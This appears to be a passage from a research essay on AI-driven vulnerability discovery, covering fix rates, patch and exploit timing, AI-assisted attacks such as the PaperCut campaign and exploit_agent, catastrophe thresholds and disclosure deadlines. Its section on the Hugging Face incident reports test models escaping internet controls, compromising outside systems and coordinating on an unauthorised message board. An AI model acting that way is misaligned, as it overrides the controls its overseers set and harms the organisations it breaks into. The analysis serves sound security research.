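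One of the simulated results also conflicts with the paper's summary. According to the summary, dividing up a network built around a few hubs can limit the spread of an attack more than faster repair alone. But when such a network was simulated with discovery at eight times the normal rate, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.657, while weakening the connections by 60% gave 0.828. Lower scores are better, so faster repair reduced risk more. Doing both gave 0.623. The two measures might cost very different amounts, so the result doesn't show which one a company should buy.

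### How many reported flaws get fixed

Real programmes differ enormously in how many of their reports lead to a fix. Lbath and colleagues group them by how a report reaches the people who can repair the code:

| Programme | How reports reach the code's owner | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 93% |
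| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automated testing systems that predate the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. The work shown here from Project Zero, a team of researchers at Google, also predates it. Big Sleep is Google's AI agent. Curated programmes choose a small number of reports and follow them up.

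The Anthropic figures come from the company's public dashboard in early November 2026. Maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed first, and 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. The other 4,458 reports had no recorded fix.

The difference between the 5% and 94% fix rates can't be attributed to careful selection alone. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in their targets, in the share of reports that are valid, and in the reports' severity and age. For example, Anthropic said in its May update that it sends unreviewed reports only to maintainers who ask for them. Of the 1,129 it had sent by then, the model rated only 175 as high or critical. Some of the rest may not be real flaws, and a busy volunteer may sensibly leave a minor one for later.

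The age of the reports can distort fix rates even more. Suppose maintainers fix every flaw exactly 60 days after it is reported, and a programme sends 100 reports in its first month, 200 in its second, 400 in its third and 800 in its fourth. At the end of the fourth month, only the first 300 of its 1,500 reports are old enough to have a fix. Its fix rate would be 20%, although maintainers will eventually fix everything. Anthropic's programme and Patch the Planet both started in 2026, so the age of their reports may partly explain their low rates.

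Comparing OSS-Fuzz with syzbot is fairer, because both counts stop 90 days after each report. Both systems send large numbers of automated reports, yet projects fixed 71% of those from OSS-Fuzz and only 26% of those from syzbot. The number of reports alone therefore doesn't explain the low rates. Projects that have made automated reports part of their routine can evidently handle a great many. Syzbot's 26% also shows that AI didn't create the backlog of bulk reports.

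By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were still within their 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. It also said that a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws that already had patches, which would make it an average for the quickest 14%.

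Owners who search their own code fix flaws much faster. Anthropic reported that companies had used its public tools to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely, it said, because they were fixing their own software. Anthropic was describing its own product, but Lbath and colleagues also found three large software makers releasing fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026, down from 50 in 2020 to 2023. When the report named an AI system as the finder, they took only 16 to 26 days, perhaps because those reports included better proof or described more urgent flaws.

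So the condition for a growing backlog probably holds at many volunteer projects but not at the biggest companies. Users of those companies' products also depend on the volunteers, because the products contain open-source code.

### Four measures of speed

Four figures often appear in arguments about whether attackers are pulling ahead. Each one times something different.

| Measure | What it times | Kind of average | Result |
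|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | From patch to first observed attack | Mean | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, about −7 in 2025 |
| Known-exploited list | From CVE record to CISA's listing | Median | 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Zero Day Initiative | From report to the vendor's fix | Median | 96 to 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026 |
| Verizon | How long organisations take to finish installing patches | Median | Up from 32 days to 43 |

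Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, produces the most alarming figure, a mean of −7 days from a flaw's patch to its first use by attackers. One zero-day that attackers used secretly for months can pull the mean far below zero, even if they first use the typical flaw after its patch. For example, if attackers first use five flaws 60 days before the patch, 10 days before it, and then 3, 10 and 22 days after it, the mean is −7 days but the median is 3 days.

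AI also can't explain most of the decline in Mandiant's figures. The mean fell by 70 days, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

Lbath and colleagues calculated the median for the known-exploited list using only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, so it excludes old flaws that attackers began exploiting later. Because a listing can come well after the first attack, the median is a poor estimate of how fast attackers act. It is more useful for detecting a change in their speed, provided that CISA's listing practices have stayed the same, and it has not changed.

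The share of flaws that attackers used very early hasn't changed much either. CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the CVE record. The security firm VulnCheck, cited by GreyNoise, separately found that attackers had used 28.96% of the exploited flaws in its 2025 data by publication day. So even an owner who installs every patch on the first day may be too late for more than a quarter of the flaws that attackers are known to use. Public exploit code has, if anything, become slower to appear. The median was 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

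The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, who then have 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and timed the cases that vendors had fixed. The median was just below the deadline year after year, which suggests that many vendors work to the deadline, so it may be a poor measure of how fast they could go. The most recent quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. The rise could be the first sign of overload or just chance.

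Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that the median time to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days, according to The Costa Rica News. Lbath and colleagues report that the same study found organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known-exploited flaws in 2025. If fewer than half were ever fully repaired, the 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs and so understates the delay.

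These measures don't conflict, because they count different things. Vendors write fixes about as quickly as before, attackers begin about as early as they have since 2022, and owners have become slower to install. The median is 5 days for attacks and 43 days for installation, but the two figures come from different sets of flaws, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give attackers' lead. Attackers are still clearly ahead, because the gap is too large for the differences between the sets to explain.

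The steady figures surprised many people who expected AI to shorten the time to attack. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have handled many more discoveries without slowing down, that attackers may not yet use AI widely, or that attackers may use it in ways the public catalogues miss. Known cases of AI-assisted attacks give some support to the last possibility.

### A zero-day exploit that Google attributes to AI

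Nobody had publicly identified a criminal zero-day exploit that AI had helped to write until May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first one Google had found. Google says that the attacker planned to use it "in a wide-scale attack" and that its discovery may have prevented the attack.

Google believes that the attacker used AI to develop the exploit, and says that discovering the exploit may have stopped the attack. If both are true, defenders wrote a fix before the attack because someone happened to notice the exploit in time. The case is good evidence that an attacker wanted to use a zero-day for mass harm, even though doing so risked revealing the flaw. It can't show how much damage the attack would have done.

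### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented case began on 27 August 2026, when PaperCut, an Australian company whose software manages printing in schools and offices, published an advisory and emergency fixes for two flaws. SC Media describes the flaws as actively exploited, so other attackers may already have used them as zero-days, but the campaign that followed used them as n-days, after the fixes were released.

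GreyNoise reconstructed what one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did next. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, he created an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the versions of the software from before and after the fix. Within about 70 minutes, his AI agents had compared the two versions and were developing exploits. Some agents built a small practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server and fictitious users, while others searched the internet for targets. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, the agents took control of a real server in Australia. By 21:00 they had an administrator account that controlled the victim's whole network.

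The full campaign started the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers, 204, belonged to the education sector, which GreyNoise thinks reflects who buys PaperCut. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which can work with other companies' models.

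Access to a print server does not by itself give an attacker control of an organisation. The agents collected credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, including a high school in the United States where it took seven minutes. The total is low partly because the attacker chose not to follow up every break-in, and partly because some victims had other defences. One of the agents' methods worked only on networks whose owners had never fixed two flaws from 2021, and a Cloudflare filter stopped at least one attack entirely.

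The attacker did not fully control his agents. He had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but by GreyNoise's count they broke into 20 servers in eight of those countries. An attacker who wants to limit the damage may therefore fail, so attackers' motives are a weaker safeguard than they were when a person chose each target.

People still made some of the decisions. GreyNoise's timeline includes a request for permission to continue, and Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation of the same campaign, found files that record interruptions by the user as well as failures and repeated attempts. Four hours is fast, but nobody knows how long a skilled attacker working without AI would have taken to attack the same flaws.

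The campaign's speed looks ordinary by the usual measures. The attacker reached his first victim four days after the patch, within the 2 to 5 days seen in CISA's listings since 2022. But he spent nearly all of that time on things other than attacking PaperCut. If he had started on 27 August and worked at the same pace, he could have reached his first victim that evening.

Slightly faster patching would not have helped much. If the share of unpatched servers halved every 43 days, about 92% would still have been unpatched when the full campaign began, five days after the patch. Halving every 32 days would have lowered that to 90%, and halving every week to 61%. Owners probably install emergency fixes faster than routine ones, so the real share may have been lower. But when attacks start this soon, owners who patch monthly are relying on attackers to choose other targets.

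### The exploit_agent server

In mid-November 2026, Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet. The system uses several language models to watch popular web applications. When a developer releases a patch, it compares the code before and after to look for the flaw, drafts an exploit and launches it without human approval. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes Google as saying it had identified attackers fully automating these steps "without a human in the loop for the first time".

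The server also held stolen data, as well as scripts for use after a break-in, including one that removes other hackers' back doors. Its records pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

The server is strong evidence that someone built and ran a system to turn patches into attacks automatically, but weaker evidence of how well the system worked or how much it did by itself. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker using language models to automate everything from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access. But NDTV notes that Google didn't say how many organisations were affected or explicitly link the stolen data to an exploit that the system had written. Eurasia Review adds that Google didn't show that every stage of each break-in was autonomous.

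Because exploit_agent starts from patches, it affects whether attackers act before a patch is installed far more than whether they act before one is written. An attacker who runs it continuously doesn't have to notice an advisory or find time to act on it, so the four idle days in the PaperCut case could disappear. If many attackers ran such systems, the time from patch to first attack should fall for flaws in popular web applications, which would be a useful sign to look for in the 2027 figures.

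Unit 42 describes a less ambitious agent, also running mainly on a DeepSeek model, that looked for known flaws, downloaded published exploit code and tried it on targets. Researchers learned about it because the agent accidentally exposed its files online. Blackpoint recovered the PaperCut attacker's files from an exposed directory, and Google found exploit_agent on an open server. Much of what is known about AI-assisted attacks therefore comes from files exposed by mistake. Attackers who secure their servers may be using AI just as much, but their break-ins would look the same as those done without it.

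## Whether mass exposure could amount to a catastrophe

The argument's last premise is that attacks on shared flaws could together do more harm than societies can absorb. No cyber attack so far has come close to doing that much harm. The PaperCut attacker broke into 440 servers within a week of the patch but took over the whole network at only 12 organisations. Models of future attacks produce much larger estimates of harm, but they assume that the attack succeeds.

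### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Specialists in cyber losses use the word "catastrophe" for fairly small events. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998. To qualify, an event must have caused at least $800 million in losses, spread over many victims. People who study threats to humanity use a much higher threshold. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses (12,500 times Johansmeyer's minimum) would count as a global catastrophe, while one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not.

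OpenAI's framework for deciding which AI capabilities need safeguards provides a useful middle level. It treats $100 billion in damage as "severe harm", according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025).

| Level | Threshold | Whose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Severe event | $100 billion in losses | OpenAI's, as Righetti reports it |
| Catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses | Bostrom and Ćirković's |
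| Existential threat | Human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers | Bostrom's, simplified |

These thresholds come from different people with different purposes. The two figures for a catastrophe imply a value of $1 million per life, whereas Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or over $8 million each. At his rate, an epidemic that killed two million people would exceed the financial threshold for a catastrophe but not the death threshold. A long but temporary loss of electricity or payments counts only through the deaths and lost output it causes.

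### Worst cases on paper

In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute tried to estimate the most damage that a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, could plausibly do to the United States. Their hypothetical worm attacked services that most Windows computers ran. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, calls the calculation crude and says it was meant to show how much society should spend on defence.

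Weaver and Paxson assumed that somebody would build such a worm and that it would work, and estimated how much it would cost. Adjusted for inflation the way Johansmeyer adjusts losses from 2004, their $50 billion is about $96 billion today. That is just under the threshold for a severe event and about a hundredth of the threshold for a catastrophe. The same worm might cost more now because more of the economy depends on computers, or less because Windows now installs most of its own updates.

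Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, published a much larger figure. With the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, it modelled an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. The five-year loss ranges from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme, which is the only version that clearly passes $10 trillion. The weighted average is $3.5 trillion.

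Lloyd's gives that version a 0.12% chance of happening within five years but also calls it a 1-in-1,000-year event, which would make 0.12% closer to a yearly chance. In that case, the five-year chance is about 0.6%. Either way, the probability is a judgement, not an observed frequency. The model also assumes that the attack succeeds and estimates how much output the world would lose afterwards. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the British government had separately found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

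The average loss is also less striking as a share of the economy. In a later scenario, Lloyd's (2024) equates $7.3 trillion over five years with 1.1% of world output. By that ratio, $3.5 trillion would be about 0.5%, and $16 trillion about 2.4%.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, had better data, because as economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York they could use records of real payments between American banks. They assumed that an attack stops one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a full day, although it can still receive them. Other banks run short because they keep paying the attacked bank and get nothing back. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day well below their usual level.

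On average, an attack on one large bank impaired only 6% of the others, but those included many of the biggest and held 38% of bank assets. The published version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowers the 38% figure to 31% of the network. The draft also tested an attack that disabled every bank using the same outside service provider. When the provider had several large and medium-sized clients, banks holding 60% of assets became impaired. This scenario is the closest any of these studies comes to the argument about shared components, though it again assumes that the provider fails.

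An impaired bank in this study is short of cash but not necessarily bankrupt, and it can usually make a delayed payment later. The total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. A central bank can lend on that scale. In 2020, the Federal Reserve added almost $3 trillion to its balance sheet in about three months. Lending would help much less if the attack had corrupted the banks' records, because nobody would know who owed what. The study shows how a successful attack on one bank could spread through the payment system, but it doesn't show that an attacker could keep a large bank offline for five days, or that the economy would fail to recover afterwards.

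### Several emergencies at once

Several flaws at once might wear out the people who have to respond, even if each flaw alone would do limited damage. *Cyber Superstorms* gives some evidence of this from Log4Shell. In one survey, 27% of organisations said they had become less secure in other areas while they dealt with it. The response took one US federal department 33,000 hours.

By the essay's count, there was about one such crisis every two years from 2014 to 2019 and about two a year from 2020 to 2025. Five of the twelve crises in the later period occurred in 2021. Some of the increase may also come from the method, because the essay treats an emergency directive from CISA as one sign of a crisis, and CISA was not yet issuing these when the count begins in 2014. The essay gives three future scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, with two to three, four to six, and eight to twelve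 crises a year.

If crises arrive at random and average two a year, the chance that another begins within four weeks of any given one is about 14%. At ten a year it is about 54%, so responders would face overlapping emergencies more often than not. These chances could be higher if discoveries cluster after each new AI model comes out.

Faghani's model of an overloaded enterprise offers one way to see why exhaustion could matter. In it, a break-in spreads through a network on its own if

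κ × ρ(M) > δ

The left side is the rate at which compromised systems lead to new compromises. M describes how strongly each system exposes the others, ρ(M) reduces that to a single number, and κ scales it. On the right, δ is the rate at which staff isolate or restore compromised systems. If the left side is 0.3 a day and δ is 0.5, the outbreak dies away. If tired staff manage only 0.25, it grows, even though the attackers have not improved. In Faghani's model, unrepaired flaws also increase the left side, so a backlog that slows recovery both raises the left side and lowers δ. The condition follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured these rates across an economy.

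October 2026 was a small test of mass exposure. In the week of the PHP2Shell shutdowns, companies also had to deal with flaws in Node.js, a common alternative to PHP, and in the streaming program Plex, as well as breaches tied to LiteLLM and the development platform Railway. An Indian certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, turned out to have used a very weak cryptographic key. According to The Indian Express, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, expected each week to feel like a new disaster for about two years, but he also expected the clean-up to leave the internet safer. Seven specialists interviewed for the same report disagreed about whether a wave of attacks would follow. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, thought the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit.

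Responders got through that week with few confirmed break-ins through PHP, but one week doesn't show how they would cope with a year of such weeks. Even so, the estimated costs fall well short of a catastrophe. *Cyber Superstorms* puts the direct cost of a Log4Shell-sized crisis at $1 billion to $10 billion. Twelve a year at the high end would cost $120 billion, which passes the threshold for a severe event only if the whole year counts as one event. By the essay's own account, its totals leave out the extra damage when crises overlap, but that damage would have to multiply the highest total by more than 80 to reach $10 trillion in a year.

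### What past attacks have cost

WannaCry and NotPetya are the best-known attacks that exploited a widely shared flaw. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. NotPetya looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data, and Western governments blamed it on Russia's military. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

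| Event | Johansmeyer's chosen estimate | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | About $8 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | $3 billion to $57 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1 billion to $5.4 billion |

Eling gives the higher WannaCry figure in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, which also describes British hospitals cancelling operations. Johansmeyer rejected the $5.4 billion figure for CrowdStrike because it didn't fit insurers' estimates of their own losses. However, that figure comes from a study of the Fortune 500, a list of large American companies, so the worldwide total could be higher than either number.

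The economy recovered quickly from the CrowdStrike outage, which is a good test of what happens when many unrelated organisations fail at the same moment. But the outage is poor evidence about deliberate destruction, because the update didn't wipe any files or spread from machine to machine, and the company that caused the problem was helping to fix it.

WannaCry and NotPetya were both n-day attacks. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March 2017, two months before WannaCry and three months before NotPetya. Their cost is evidence about slow patching, and no computer would have been patched against a worm that used a real zero-day. If 90% of computers already had the fix when NotPetya struck, a zero-day version might have reached ten times as many. NotPetya cost about $13 billion in today's money, so ten times the damage would be $130 billion. That would be severe, but a catastrophe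 would require about 770 times NotPetya's damage.

The losses from individual events in Johansmeyer's catalogue add up to about $356 billion, adjusted for inflation, although his totals by category add up to about $378 billion. His earlier count, in The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, was $326.4 billion. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) puts losses from natural disasters at $635.8 billion in 2024 alone. Even by the reinsurer Munich Re's figure, which was about half as much, natural disasters that year cost roughly as much as a quarter of a century of major cyber events.

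The catalogue's data is weak, as Johansmeyer admits. Four email worms from 2000 to 2004 account for about 60% of the total, and the figures for three of them rest largely on one consultancy, mi2g, which other specialists accused of spreading fear. The catalogue lists MyDoom at $38 billion in 2004 dollars. That same year, Weaver and Paxson estimated the damage from a worst-case worm at $50 billion. It is hard to believe that an ordinary email worm did three quarters as much damage as one built to be destructive would do. If the early figures are too high, the fall in losses since then is less steep than Johansmeyer finds.

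The catalogue also omits Log4Shell, although responding to it probably cost billions, and a total in dollars doesn't capture stolen secrets or the harm to patients whose operations came too late. But all the listed events from 2009 onwards come to only about $24 billion, so these omissions would have to be enormous to change the comparison with $10 trillion.

The historical record is much better evidence that cyber catastrophes have been rare than that they will remain rare. Even if no event from 1998 to 2024 cost more than $100 billion, the yearly chance of one could have been as high as about 10%, because at that rate there would still be about a one in 20 chance of 27 years without one. This calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which people who worry about AI dispute.

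### Why attackers haven't done worse

Most known flaws are never used in an attack. *Cyber Superstorms* puts the share that are used at 0.5% of 48,000 disclosed vulnerabilities, or about 240. This suggests that finding twice as many flaws would not double the harm. The figure is less informative about the worst case, because one flaw in the right place may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Whether the share stays this low as AI spreads depends on why attackers ignore the other 99.5%. AI could raise it considerably if attackers simply lack the time to turn those flaws into attacks, but will make little difference if the flaws are useless to them.

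Labour has been one limit on the damage from mass exposure. After getting in, an attacker has to find the valuable systems, avoid the defenders and repeat this work for each victim. Motive is another limit. A ransomware gang needs victims who can still pay, so it has nothing to gain from wrecking an entire economy. A government may want to damage an enemy but not its own companies, which run much of the same software.

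NotPetya shows that the last problem, control, doesn't always deter attackers. The attack was aimed mainly at Ukraine but reached at least 65 countries, including Russia itself. Seeing that risk may persuade an attacker not to release a worm, but an attacker who misjudges it may do far more damage than he intended. The PaperCut attacker did so on a small scale when his agents broke into servers in countries he had told them to avoid.

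### What the Hugging Face incident shows about labour

The clearest evidence that AI agents can replace human attackers comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. The main cause was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

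About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If all 700 had worked without a break, they would have put in about 100,000 hours, roughly what one person works in 50 years. That is an upper limit, and much of the work may have been repetition, but no ordinary criminal group could assign 700 people to one target for a week.

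These numbers come from an outside investigation by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They depended on OpenAI for access, and the company could redact their report, though METR says it noted any redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

The incident weakens the usual reassurance that a shortage of labour limits attacks, because labour was plentiful. It also weakens the argument that mass harm requires somebody who wants it, at least for break-ins, because nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to find a way past a hacking test.

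But the incident provides very little evidence about destruction on a wide scale. Hundreds of agents concentrated on a few organisations, whereas a catastrophe would require attackers to compromise a great many and cause damage that the owners couldn't quickly repair. The published accounts describe compromised systems but mention no wrecked ones. The agents also had the computing power of a leading AI company, which few attackers could afford.

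The PaperCut campaign hit more targets, but the attackers rarely got far into their systems. Together, the two cases suggest that AI has removed much of the labour needed to break in. Neither shows that AI can keep thousands of organisations from recovering, which an attacker would have to do to cause a catastrophe rather than a week of very costly disruption.

### Which harms can be undone

Software differs from the other domains mainly because the damage is easier to recover from. A company can usually rebuild wiped computers if it kept backups the attacker couldn't reach. It can't recover lost working time or make leaked secrets secret again, but most of the economy's buildings, machines and people survive the attack. A society can therefore suffer very large losses from attacks on software and still be able to rebuild.

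Attacks on software can also kill indirectly, especially by cutting off electricity. Hospitals run out of fuel for their generators, water pumps stop, and people who depend on medical equipment or heating at home are in danger. A 2015 Lloyd's scenario cited by Johansmeyer estimated that a cyber attack that blacked out the northeastern United States would cost $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, well into the range of a severe event. Johansmeyer puts little trust in such forecasts because they are based on so little data.

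The death toll in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 is a rough guide to how many people a long power loss could kill. Parts of the island had no electricity for most of a year, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February. That is about 0.09% of the population, which in a region of 50 million people would be about 45,000 deaths. The hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, so the power loss caused only some of the deaths in Puerto Rico.

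A death toll of 45,000 would be a disaster, but it is less than half a percent of Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million. To kill even 45,000 people, attackers would have to keep the power off for months. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power for hours, and attackers trying to do more damage would have to get past protective equipment and crews who can operate the grid by hand. A longer blackout across several countries could kill many more people, but no good estimate of the toll exists.

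A contagious pathogen is different because it keeps spreading after the attacker stops. Righetti estimates that an engineered virus would kill about 2.5 million people if it started an epidemic, with a plausible range of 100,000 to 10 million. The top of that range reaches the threshold for a catastrophe. He puts the current chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. If AI could teach many more people to make a virus and help them plan an attack, he thinks that chance might rise to 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his work gave a central estimate of 0.6%.

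Lloyd's used the same partners to model a pandemic and the attack on payments, so the two can be compared more directly. The pandemic costs $13.6 trillion on average, with a range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. That average is nearly four times the cyber attack's and is above the $10 trillion threshold, which the cyber attack clearly passes only in its most extreme version.

History offers less support for the biological estimates than for those about software. Natural pandemics have killed millions of people, but whether a terrorist could make and release such a pathogen is much less certain. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The deadliest such attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs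 in biology and medicine every year, so a lack of trained people can't be the only reason attacks are so rare.

There is also little evidence that AI has changed this. In a trial that Transformer describes, 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks using either a language model or the ordinary internet. Only 5% to 7% of each group finished the three main tasks, and the model made no significant difference. But the trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what newer models could do or how much they could help a trained virologist.

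Of the three domains, biology has the most plausible path to a catastrophe. The size of the possible harm is well supported, but estimates of its probability rest mostly on expert judgement. Attacks on power and other infrastructure, a worm, or an attack on payments could cause a severe event, though by the more reliable estimates none has yet done so. There is very little evidence for an existential threat in any of the three domains. Even ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of the world's population. The specialists Transformer interviewed doubted that even the best virologists could now design a pathogen that was both extremely lethal and highly contagious, though one of them was worried by how uncertain that judgement was.

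The biological danger gives only limited support to the argument about zero-days, because it doesn't depend on many systems being exposed at once. One group with one virus would be enough. Righetti estimates that AI adds to the risk by making about 11 times as many people able to make a virus and more of them likely to try, while the share who would be caught or stopped stays the same. The blind spot in DNA screening involved toxins, not contagious viruses, and the 1918 influenza test succeeded without any redesigned protein. Shared, undiscovered flaws therefore matter most in software, where the harm has so far been costly but recoverable, and least in biology, where the possible harm is largest.

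## When to tell whom about a flaw

The harm a software flaw does depends partly on who learns of it first, which the person who finds it can partly control. A researcher can publish the details at once, tell only the people who can fix the flaw, or tell nobody. Most researchers have long told the people who can fix it and given them a deadline, commonly 90 days. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced a move towards 30 days, because AI now often leads several people to the same flaw.

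### Publication, embargo or silence

In the invented example of the Tallow library, a researcher found the flaw on 12 January, criminals attacked a payroll firm with it on 27 February, and the maintainer released a fix on 24 March. If the researcher had published on the first day, the payroll firm could have switched Tallow off in time. But every attacker could have used the flaw until the maintainer released a fix, which would have taken it 71 days at its actual pace. If the researcher had kept quiet, nobody would have been working on a fix when the criminals attacked.

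Each choice makes sense under different conditions:

| Choice | Rediscovery | Repair | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Frequent | Fast, or owners can protect themselves without a fix | Probably know already |
| Coordinated disclosure | Uncommon during the embargo | Possible before the deadline | Probably don't know yet |
| Secrecy | Very rare | Slow or impossible | Don't know and are unlikely to find out |

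Coordinated disclosure has a deadline because nobody can be sure that attackers don't already know about the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) argued that attackers find the same flaws often enough to justify hurrying vendors, even though a finder can't tell whether attackers have found a particular one. Lbath and colleagues note that the embargo is based on the assumption that discovery is scarce.

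### From 90 days to 30

In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic described the usual convention, which it also follows. The finder publishes the flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to install the patch. Google's Project Zero, which did much to establish the 90-day deadline, waited 30 days after a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, a flaw that a vendor fixed on day 47 became public on day 77.

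Project Zero replaced that policy on 13 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic announced a change for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others.

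| Rule | Full details if the vendor fixes the flaw on day 20 | Details if there is no fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, since then | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, flaws reported in 2026 | About day 65 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws reported from 2027 | About day 50 | Day 30 |

For now, Project Zero's change keeps the details of quickly fixed flaws private for longer, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. Oddly, under Anthropic's new rule, an unfixed flaw can become public before the full details of a fixed one. The deadline is meant to put pressure on a vendor that has no fix, and the delay after a fix is meant to give owners time to install it.

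Project Zero no longer thinks that this extra time protects anyone. The team argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The PaperCut attacker's agents, for example, went from comparing two versions to controlling a real server in under four hours. Still, many attackers are less capable than he was, and a published explanation would save them work. Anthropic's 30 days probably protect owners from those weaker attackers but do little against the stronger ones.

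The two also disagree about severity. Project Zero uses one deadline for everything it reports because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for serious flaws, which encourages vendors to fix them first. Vendors have a reason to do so, because attackers can do more harm with a severe flaw once they have found it.

Both allow exceptions. Anthropic may give 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and it may adjust the deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex. It aims to publish within seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero still allows extra time for some hardware flaws, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

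### When several people find the same flaw

The PHP flaws show how an embargo can fail even when everyone involved means well. Three parties reported the same underlying weakness to the maintainers within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it four days before the fix came out. The maintainers couldn't know how many others had found it without reporting it.

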